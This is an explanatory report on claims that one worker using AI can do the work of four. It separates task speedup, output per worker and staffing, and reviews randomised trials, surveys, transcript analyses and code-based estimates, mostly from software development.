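# Can one worker with AI do the job of four? Task speed, output and staffing in white-collar work

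## What it means to say one worker can do the job of four

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code and other material from written instructions. Office workers have used them widely since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at first as chatbots that answered questions and drafted short passages. More recent systems, called agents, carry out a whole assignment with little supervision. For example, a coding agent can read a company's code, change it, run it and fix what breaks. As the tools improved, executives and workers began to say that one worker with AI can now do what three, four or ten did before.

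No one person seems to have coined the one-for-four version, and the number varies by speaker. On Meta's earnings call of 28 January 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that "a single very talented person" was now accomplishing projects that used to need big teams. In May, Rob Collie put the ratio at three in *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first* (Collie, 2026). Collie runs P3 Adaptive, a 50-person data consulting firm that had never employed a traditional software developer because a team of three would not have paid for itself. One developer who could do the work of three did, and the firm hired one in January and another in April. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, put the ratio at ten in an October post quoted in Free Press Journal's *1 Smart Person Using AI Can Do The Work Of 10 People*.

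The figure of four appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a new model in Anthropic's Claude series, as they would without AI. Anthropic expects that the true factor was somewhat lower, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, later put it at about 2.5. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff had reported a gain of only 50%.

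Zuckerberg was talking about projects, Collie about a hiring decision, Vembu about a risk to jobs, and Anthropic's researchers about their own output. A ratio of one to four can mean that a task takes a quarter of the time, that a worker produces four times as much, that a firm finishes four times as much per employee, or that a firm keeps a quarter of its staff. Each of the first three can be true without the next one being true.

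### Tasks, workers, firms and staff

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a memo, a reconciled account or a code change. A job is a bundle of tasks. Economists break jobs into tasks using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. *Nela Richardson has a rare window into how AI is changing work* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one such project under way at the payroll company ADP, where a team extracts work activities from millions of job postings, matches them to the catalogue and uses payroll records to assign a wage to each.

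The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that when AI takes over only a worker's routine tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and may become more valuable to the firm, but when AI can do all of the tasks, the firm can replace the worker. Imas adds that jobs made up of few tasks are at more risk, because adopting AI is costly and a firm has more reason to pay for it when AI can automate the entire job.

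For a single task, the natural measure is the speedup, which is the time the task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Speedups can be very large. Yasmeen Ahmad, a Google Cloud executive, told Fortune (2026) that the energy company AES had cut a 14-day auditing and data entry process to one hour. If those were eight-hour working days, the speedup is 112. This doesn't show that one AES employee now does the job of 112, because the 14 days may include time when papers sat waiting, and the people who ran the process presumably had other duties that take as long as before.

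Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what a worker produces over the whole job. It is harder to pin down than speedup, because a job has no single stopwatch, and people who report a fourfold uplift may have different comparisons in mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several of them:

- The company would do equally well if its staff gave up AI but worked four times as fast at everything, meetings included.
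- The company would do equally well if it gave up AI but had four times as many people of similar skill and knowledge.
- The work that staff did last week would have taken them four times as long without AI.

The popular claim is closest to having four times as many people. Redwood Research rates that as worth much less than having everyone work at four times the speed, which makes sense because four people have to divide the work and keep one another informed. Collie counts it as a saving for the employer when one developer does the work of three, since that developer draws one salary and needs one manager.

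The comparison with last week's work tends to overstate what AI saves, because people with AI take on work they would never have done by hand. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a human four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so the company got useful fixes but did not save four years of an engineer's salary.

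METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work about changes in both their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported change in value was a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Collie attributes the factor of three to research by METR and Anthropic, and it matches METR's figure for speed. Using the figures for value, the new developer at P3 Adaptive would be doing the work of 1.4 to 2 people.

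Average gains across a workforce are also much smaller than the most striking individual ones. On the call where Zuckerberg spoke of one talented person replacing a big team, Meta's finance chief said output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, and 80% over a year for the heaviest users of AI coding tools, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026).

A firm's output per employee is what it finishes and sells, divided by the number of people on its payroll. This can rise much less than the output of the workers who use AI most, because AI hardly affects some employees' work, and what one person produces faster may only wait longer for the next person to handle it. Anthropic makes the claim about whole firms too, writing that companies with 100 employees are increasingly able to match the work of companies with 1,000, but it gives no measured example.

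Headcount is the number of people a firm employs. It can fall without layoffs if the firm hires fewer people than leave. Announcements such as Meta's April 2026 plan to cut 8,000 employees concern only headcount and don't measure what the remaining staff produce.

### From output per worker to headcount

The last two quantities are tied together by arithmetic. Output per worker is output divided by headcount, so headcount is output divided by output per worker. Comparing a firm before and after it adopts AI gives:

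**new headcount ÷ old headcount = growth in output ÷ growth in output per worker**

Growth is expressed as a factor, so output that doubles has grown by a factor of 2. If output per worker quadruples on a team of four and total output stays the same, the firm needs 4 × 1 ÷ 4 = 1 person. If total output doubles, the firm needs two people, and if total output quadruples, it needs all four. The table also shows smaller gains for the same team.

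| Output per worker | People needed if output is unchanged | If output doubles | If output quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Twice as high | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Four times as high | 1 | 2 | 4 |

"One worker can do the job of four" therefore implies a three-quarters cut in staff only in the bottom left corner of the table, where output per worker has quadrupled and the firm sells no more than before. Collie's forecast that a team of ten at a large software company will ship what a team of twenty used to ship belongs in the same column, one row up. Collie expects small firms like P3 Adaptive to hire more developers, because developers have become worth hiring there for the first time. Vembu likewise expects the amount of work to grow, because industries that could never afford software engineers or digital marketers now can. If the amount of work stayed fixed,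 one person doing the work of ten would put nine in ten out of work.

The number of searches a worker can handle, output per person and headcount can change by very different amounts within one firm. In *Measure AI by the Work Your Team Can Handle*, Ermacora (2026), co-founder of a small finance and accounting staffing business, writes that a matcher, the employee who finds candidates for a client's vacancy, used to handle one or two searches at a time and can now handle five to eight. That is a bit more than four times as many, taking the middle of each range. Over the past year the business grew by nearly 100% with no change in headcount on its recruiting and matching teams. Output per person in those teams therefore roughly doubled, assuming their output grew in step with the business.

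So a matcher's capacity rose about fourfold, output per worker about doubled, and no one lost a job. Part of the gap may be because handling more searches at once doesn't necessarily mean completing proportionally more in a month, and part may be because clients did not bring enough searches to fill the new capacity. These are one executive's own figures. Ermacora also estimates that without AI, the firm would have needed two more matchers and several more recruiters to grow as it did. Payroll records alone would miss this, since any effect of AI on employment at the firm came through people it never hired.

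The identity holds by definition, but it can't predict headcount without a forecast of output. Output depends partly on AI, because work that costs less to produce may find more buyers. The identity also leaves out hours worked. If each hour of work yields four times as much and output stays the same, the firm can keep one of its four people full time, or keep all four for a quarter of the week. One economist makes this point about the whole economy in Lichtenberg (2026), *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, arguing that a three-day working week and a 40% unemployment rate amount to the same thing. Both remove two fifths of the working time, and which one happens depends on how employers and workers divide the hours.

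### How a code change reaches users

Much of the evidence on AI and output comes from programming, where the work leaves detailed records. Reading those records takes some knowledge of how software gets made.

A programmer, or an agent under a programmer's direction, writes or edits code and saves each step as a commit. When the change is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a set of commits submitted for review. Automated tests run on the change, and a colleague reads it, asks for corrections if needed and approves it. The programmer then merges it into the team's shared code. Later the company sends users a new version of the software, called a release. Careful teams send it to a small share of users first to limit the damage from any fault.

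Researchers can count output at each of these stages, and the answer depends heavily on which one they choose. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A pull request may contain one corrected line or a whole new feature, so the count alone does not show how much Cherny got done. Lines of code have the same weakness. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that factor "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Releases are closer to what customers receive, but they also vary in size, and a company may issue them on a fixed schedule regardless of how much code its engineers write.

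The stages also explain why writing code faster doesn't always mean delivering it faster. Code that an agent writes in minutes still has to pass review. At Anthropic, human review now limits the whole process because AI speeds it up little. In response, the company has Claude check every proposed change before it can merge. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that attention elsewhere is also moving from writing code to code review, security review and safe rollout. Other office work has its own stages. At Ermacora's firm, specialists assess the candidates, the matcher adjusts a ranked list of 50 that AI helps prepare, and the colleague who deals with the client reviews the final recommendations before they go out.

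### Trials and comparisons over time

Most of the figures so far are people's own estimates or before-and-after counts, which can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. Two research designs come closer to isolating that effect.

A randomised controlled trial randomly selects which people or tasks get AI. In early 2025, for example, METR randomly selected which coding issues open-source developers could use AI on. Because the selection is random, any difference in results beyond chance is the effect of AI. Trials give the firmest evidence on how long tasks take, but they are usually too short, and cover too small a part of a firm, to show what happens to sales or staffing.

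A difference-in-differences study compares how outcomes changed over time among workers or firms that adopted AI with how they changed among those that had not yet adopted it. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a rise in interest rates, cancels out. Such a study can follow real firms for years and measure changes in sales and employment. But its result is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, and firms that adopt early may have been growing faster anyway.

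## Randomised trials of how much faster people work with AI

A trial of task speed produces two average times, one for the tasks on which people could use AI and one for the tasks on which they could not. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, combine the two into a percentage change in time:

**change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1**

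If tasks average 60 minutes without AI and 45 minutes with it, the time falls by 25% and the speedup is 60 ÷ 45, or 1.33. Halving the time gives a speedup of 2. A speedup of 4 requires a 75% cut in time and means a person produces 300% more per hour on that task.

Studies use "faster" to mean either that a task takes less time or that people do more work per hour. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) reported that programmers with AI were 56% faster, meaning that they took 56% less time to finish the task. They therefore worked at about 2.3 times the speed of programmers without AI, not 1.56 times.

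### Early studies of chatbots and coding assistants

Later papers usually cite the same five early studies. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave professionals writing tasks. Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server. In *Navigating the jagged technological frontier*, Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues (2023) tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Cui and colleagues (2025) followed developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer support agents at a software firm. They used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of an AI assistant that the firm introduced in stages, rather than running a randomised trial.

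| Study | Participants | AI tool | Result with AI | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | ChatGPT | 40% less time | 1.7 |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers | GitHub Copilot | 56% less time | 2.3 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | GPT-4 | 25% faster | about 1.3 |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | GitHub Copilot | 26% more completed tasks | 1.3 |
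| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | about 5,200 support agents | Assistant that suggests replies | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 1.15 |

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that all five trials tested tools that complete a person's code or answer questions in conversation, rather than agents.

The largest speedup comes from the most artificial task, building a basic web server. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software work, and that the AI's training data probably contained many similar programs. A 2024 trial at Google by Paradis and colleagues also used a task that the researchers set, and found a smaller time saving of 21%. Cui and colleagues studied real work, but they counted pull requests, which vary in size, instead of timing a fixed task.

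Less experienced people tended to gain more. In customer support, novices resolved 34% more issues per hour. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that in the study by Cui and colleagues, senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. AI could also make work worse. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem beyond GPT-4's ability, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

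*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual productivity gain at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments, with outliers in both directions. One worker doing the job of four would be a gain of 300%, which is five times the top of the range for controlled studies and ten times the top of the range for workplaces. Some of the underlying figures measure time saved rather than extra output, but even a 60% cut in time makes work only 2.5 times as fast.

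The ranges are a better guide to easy tasks than to hard ones. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives the same figures and reports that over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Much professional work has unclear goals, depends on other people's work and requires knowledge that nobody has written down.

### METR's first trial: slower work that felt faster

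METR designed its first trial to test AI on such work. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing errors and adding features, and split any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look good by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards.

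On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. After adjusting for task difficulty, the tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The difference in raw averages was 34%, but judging by the developers' own forecasts, the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to AI.

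For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results and expectations compare as follows:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers thought AI had given them a speedup of 1.25, but the measured figure was 0.84, which means AI slowed them down. They misjudged this even after weeks of using AI, although they forecast fairly well which tasks would take longer.

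The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They also spent somewhat more time idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code.

Becker and colleagues think that five things contributed to the slowdown: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about each project. They caution that the evidence for each cause is only suggestive. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, which may partly explain why they thought they were working faster than they were.

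Inexperience with the tool does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the slowdown was similar among those who had, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. A stronger objection to the trial is that its setting was unusually hard for AI. Becker and colleagues accept this, and write that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or in code that a developer does not know. The trial also had only 16 participants.

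*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks too. About 1,000 people did tasks either alone or with GPT-4o while a hidden timer ran, and a separate group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take. Neither experiment gives a correction that fits everyone's estimates, but both are reasons not to treat a worker's report of "four times as fast" as a measurement.

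### METR's second trial and the loss of the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. As in the first trial, developers listed their tasks in advance and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI on, but it now paid them $50 an hour.

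| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with AI making no difference. Even at the most favourable ends of the intervals, the speedups are only 1.6 and 1.2 times. However, METR (2026) considers the results an unreliable guide to AI's effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they brought.

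More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most reluctant to work without it, so the developers who declined probably gain more from it than average. Their absence makes the measured speedup too low. The pay cut to $50 an hour probably contributed to the refusals, since it compensated developers less for working without AI.

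Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. This also makes the measured speedup too low, and even a few missing tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer holds back the tenth, the trial will show no speedup.

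Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest, the average time recorded without AI is too short, and the measured speedup is again too low.

When developers use several agents at once, errors in recording their time could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task, works on something unrelated for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. Recording the full hour makes AI look too slow, because the developer also got other work done. Recording only the 10 minutes could make AI look too fast if it leaves out time spent giving instructions or switching between tasks. METR reports that developers found their time hard to record in these cases, but does not estimate the direction of the error.

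Developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Task times would understate AI's benefit if it led developers to write more tests, and overstate it if it led them to accept worse code. Some had also started choosing different kinds of task because they had agents, which affects how much a faster task is worth.

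METR concludes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup for these developers. It thinks refusals and withheld tasks affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the most active users of AI. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, partly because participants said so, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

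The tasks that developers did submit show few signs of very large speedups. The blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected a substantial saving, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These estimates don't show how much time AI saves on the tasks that developers kept out of the trial.

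These trials get harder to run as AI improves, because they need people to do some of their work without it. The more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to that and the more tasks they will hold back. METR could pay more and run shorter, more intensive trials. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, with each using AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then no longer hold back a task for fear that it would be randomly assigned to be done without AI, but even more people would refuse to join. METR is also using surveys, and its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses records of METR staff's work with agents. Neither method has a control group.

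### Newer trials in consulting, law, accounting and design

Another solution is to give everyone the same tasks. Participants then can't hold back the ones where AI helps most, and many people who wouldn't give up AI for weeks will give it up for an hour. But the tasks have to be short and self-contained, so they resemble a real job less than METR's did.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 AI models, the oldest being Llama 2 (2023) and the newest GPT-5 (2025). Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, evaluating contracts with suppliers and drawing up a project schedule. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

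People with AI earned $1.24 in base pay per minute, against $0.69 for people without it. Base pay was the same for every acceptable task, so people with AI completed about 1.8 times as many acceptable tasks per minute. Their average grade was also higher, at 3.9 against 3.3. With bonuses included, they earned about 2.5 times as much per minute, although this partly reflects the threshold Merali set for a bonus.

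The gains came mostly from analysis and writing, where AI added $0.83 a minute to base pay. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was only $0.18 a minute and could easily have been due to chance. But participants used AI through a chat window and had to carry out most of those steps themselves. An agent that can operate those programs might produce a much larger gain.

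Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, going from a 1.8-fold speedup to a fourfold one would take almost ten years. This projection assumes that people keep working through a chat window, so it is a poor guide to how much agents will speed up work.

The quality of people's work with AI did not improve with newer models. Merali's summary, *Scaling laws for economic impacts*, reports that on the analytical tasks people working alone averaged 3.5 out of 7 and people with AI about 4.3, whichever model they had. The best models scored above 6 alone. People improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse. The trial doesn't show why, and one reader objected that the flat trend may depend on two unusual models. If the result holds, people's checking and editing can undo part of a better model's advantage on short written tasks.

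Researchers at Harvard Business School planned a trial of AI agents in a large company for February 2026. They registered a plan, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, to compare different ways of designing and governing agents, including agents that draw on local knowledge of the work.

Law has produced some of the largest speedups. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an early trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Schwarcz and colleagues (2026), then tested two more advanced tools on six tasks. Vincent AI looks up legal sources before it answers, and o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, first works through the problem in steps.

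Productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the six tasks, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). The largest gain, on one task, made productivity 2.4 times as high as without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained invented facts or cases about as often as work done without AI. Work done with o1-preview had deeper analysis but more of these errors. A practising lawyer would have to find and remove them before filing anything, which would use up some of the time saved. The participants were students, and the early studies suggest that experienced lawyers might gain less.

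The best-known figures for accounting come from comparing accountants who use AI with those who don't. Researchers at Stanford and MIT examined the records of 79 small and medium-sized companies and surveyed 277 accountants, according to CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025). Those who used AI finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and handled 55% more clients a week. Better-organised accountants may have adopted AI sooner and also closed the books faster, so the study can't show how much of the difference AI caused. Two registered trials could provide firmer evidence. Under the plan for *Human + AI in Accounting*, accountants in 15 teams would be assigned AI by coin flip. *The use of AI in accounting tasks* compares professionals' work with and without AI on different types of task.

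A September 2026 trial of design work found a much smaller time saving than the legal trials. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, which produces working prototypes from written instructions. The authors work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty product designers and 50 product managers, who plan products but do not usually design them, had to switch a social media app to dark colours, add an item to a menu and make a comment panel open when a user clicked an icon. A moderator stopped the clock only when the result matched a reference image, so nobody could save time by handing in worse work.

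Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time, making them about 1.25 times as fast. Leaving out those who did not finish weakens the comparison, because the tool may have affected who finished. Product managers saved the most time, mainly on the simpler tasks. Designers saved time only on the comment panel, the hardest of the three tasks, and had no statistically significant saving overall. A company might therefore gain more from letting product managers make simple changes themselves than from speeding up its designers.

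## Estimates without a control group: surveys, transcripts and counts of code

Most claims that AI makes people three, four or more times as productive come from methods that don't compare people with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that developers increasingly decline to join trials that would require them to work without AI. Surveys, records of AI sessions and counts of finished code avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. Some of these methods rely on the worker or another AI model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, while others compare this year's volume of work with last year's.

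### Surveys

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months.

The median respondent's threefold gain in speed came with a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked about value, meaning what the respondent's team or managers would find valuable, in three ways:

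- How many months would it have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of the respondent, without AI, would the team have to hire as a replacement?
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

METR had expected answers about speed to be higher than answers about value, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. It gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose this takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 120 hours by hand, while the other 36 hours of work go no faster. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is of little use, the value of the week's work has hardly changed.

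METR expected the question about copies to produce higher answers than the question about months, because several people have to coordinate, but the answers were not clearly higher. The questions about months and fractions should have given matching answers, because taking twice as long to produce the same value means producing half as much value in the same time, but the answers differed noticeably. Some of the variation between surveys may therefore come from wording alone.

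Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times, well short of four.

The sample was far from representative. METR got responses from only about 2% of the people it emailed, but from a much larger share of its staff and contacts. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought more about AI than their colleagues or hold unusual views, so the results may not apply to technical workers in general.

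METR has several reasons to suspect that the answers are too high. In its first trial, developers' estimates of AI's effect on task time were too favourable by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, though AI may also help less with the work they do.

METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could view public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Two others made claims about their agents that METR found hard to believe. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two had not written enough for METR to judge. This doesn't rule out tenfold gains, but METR found no convincing case of one.

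Respondents' willingness to pay for AI is a possible check on their estimates, since a worker who really produces twice as much with it should be reluctant to lose it. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, because an employer gets much of the benefit when an employee produces more and because METR had to use Claude to guess what respondents earned.

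Anthropic's surveys of its own staff are smaller and less detailed. The surveys for two Claude models that preceded Mythos Preview had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic ran the later poll of 130 people, whose median answer was fourfold, on the workplace chat service Slack. Redwood Research objects that Anthropic has published almost nothing about how seriously it ran the poll or how it interprets the fourfold figure.

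In other surveys, people estimate how many hours they save, and the implied gains are smaller. The software company Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries in 2025, and 68% of developers said AI saved them more than 10 hours a week. A year later, only 26% reported saving 10 hours or more, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Someone who saves 10 hours and fills them with more work gets 50 hours' worth done in a 40-hour week, or 1.25 times as much, whereas getting four times as much done would require saving 120 hours a week.

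The fall is surprising, because AI tools improved over that year and METR's respondents thought their gains had grown. Developers may be spending more of the saved time correcting AI output. They may also have grown used to AI and no longer remember well how long tasks took without it, or the two years' samples may differ.

### Transcripts of work with AI

Records of what people did with AI reduce the reliance on memory. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. Each transcript contains the person's instructions and everything the agent did in response. For each person and day, METR calculated a "time savings factor", the speedup on whatever the person did with Claude Code that day. It took this measure from an earlier Anthropic study of Claude conversations.

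METR measured the time a person spent with AI by splitting the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if the person was directing several agents at the time.

METR had to use a model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts by summarising the agent's actions. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. METR instructed GPT-5 to leave out failed and abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and the fixing of trivial errors that the agent had introduced.

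| Staff member | Time savings factor | Average number of main agents running | Hours with Claude Code per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

After METR allowed for day-to-day variation, the plausible factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Three of the seven people were above four, and one was at almost exactly four.

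The clearest difference between the top and the bottom of the table is how many agents people ran at once. Staff member A often had more than ten terminal windows open, wrote detailed plans, and let agents work alone for one to three hours while starting others. The estimated time without AI includes the work these agents did, but the time with AI leaves out the hours they ran, except when A typed something. In one session, A typed two messages asking an agent to assess 23 software tools against a specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, so the session counted as 196 times as fast. Such extreme sessions do not explain A's high average, because A's typical session also had a high factor.

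METR studied only seven people, so it can't show that running more agents caused the higher factors. People may run several agents when they have many simple tasks to hand out, and the extra tasks may be worth less. But if the effect is real, METR's first trial may have missed part of what AI can do, because the developers in that trial worked on one task at a time.

GPT-5's estimates are another source of error. METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff, and they were typically within a factor of two to three. If GPT-5 is wrong by a factor of two, a reported speedup of 6 could be 3 or 12. Most of its errors were time estimates that were longer than the staff's. It tended to count an agent's work as successful if the person left without complaining, and it could not detect when a later session undid earlier work. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup at the end of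 the day, and all their estimates were below the calculated figure.

Counting ten-minute windows can understate or overstate how long a person worked. It records no time for someone who spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing, and ten minutes for someone who sends one short message.

METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound on uplift and thinks the true uplift is substantially lower, because much of the work would not have happened without AI. One staff member reviewed eight of their own finished pull requests and judged that they would have skipped three and a half of them without AI. Those made up 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. If they had no value, a speedup of 5 would correspond to an uplift of about 2.7. They presumably had some value, so the right figure would lie between 2.7 and 5.

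The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with it for four hours at four times the usual speed and then spends four hours in meetings. Without Claude Code, the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast overall. Help from other AI tools could raise this figure, though METR doubts that this mattered much for its own staff.

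### Judging finished code

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, applied METR's idea to code that a team had accepted. It used the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which shows each change and who made it. Between April 2025 and June 2026, the project merged 7,524 pull requests from about 500 accounts. Epoch focused on 41 core contributors who had permission to change the shared code directly.

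Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would need to produce each pull request without AI. Their input was the pull request's title and description, the number of lines changed in each file, and a sample of the code. Epoch took the middle estimate, divided it evenly among the days when the contributor had saved work on that pull request, and then totaled each contributor's hours by day.

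The results below count contributor-days, meaning one person's work on one day. The first and last quarters are incomplete.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Share with at least 12 hours of unaided work | Share with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

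Epoch chose 24 hours because nobody could do that much work by hand in a day. The share of days reaching that threshold rose from 2% to 8% in a year, but the 2% comes from only two days out of 101. The larger samples from late 2025 are a better baseline, and the share has risen more steeply since then, from about 1% to 8%.

For someone who works eight hours, 24 hours of unaided work is a factor of three, and 32 hours would be a factor of four. Very productive days were becoming more common but were still unusual. In the second quarter of 2026, three quarters of contributor-days held less than 12 hours. Contributors may also have written code elsewhere, reviewed colleagues' changes or sat in meetings, none of which counts towards their total. The method can also put too much work into one day, because if an engineer spends four days on a change but saves it only on the last, all the hours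 are counted on that day.

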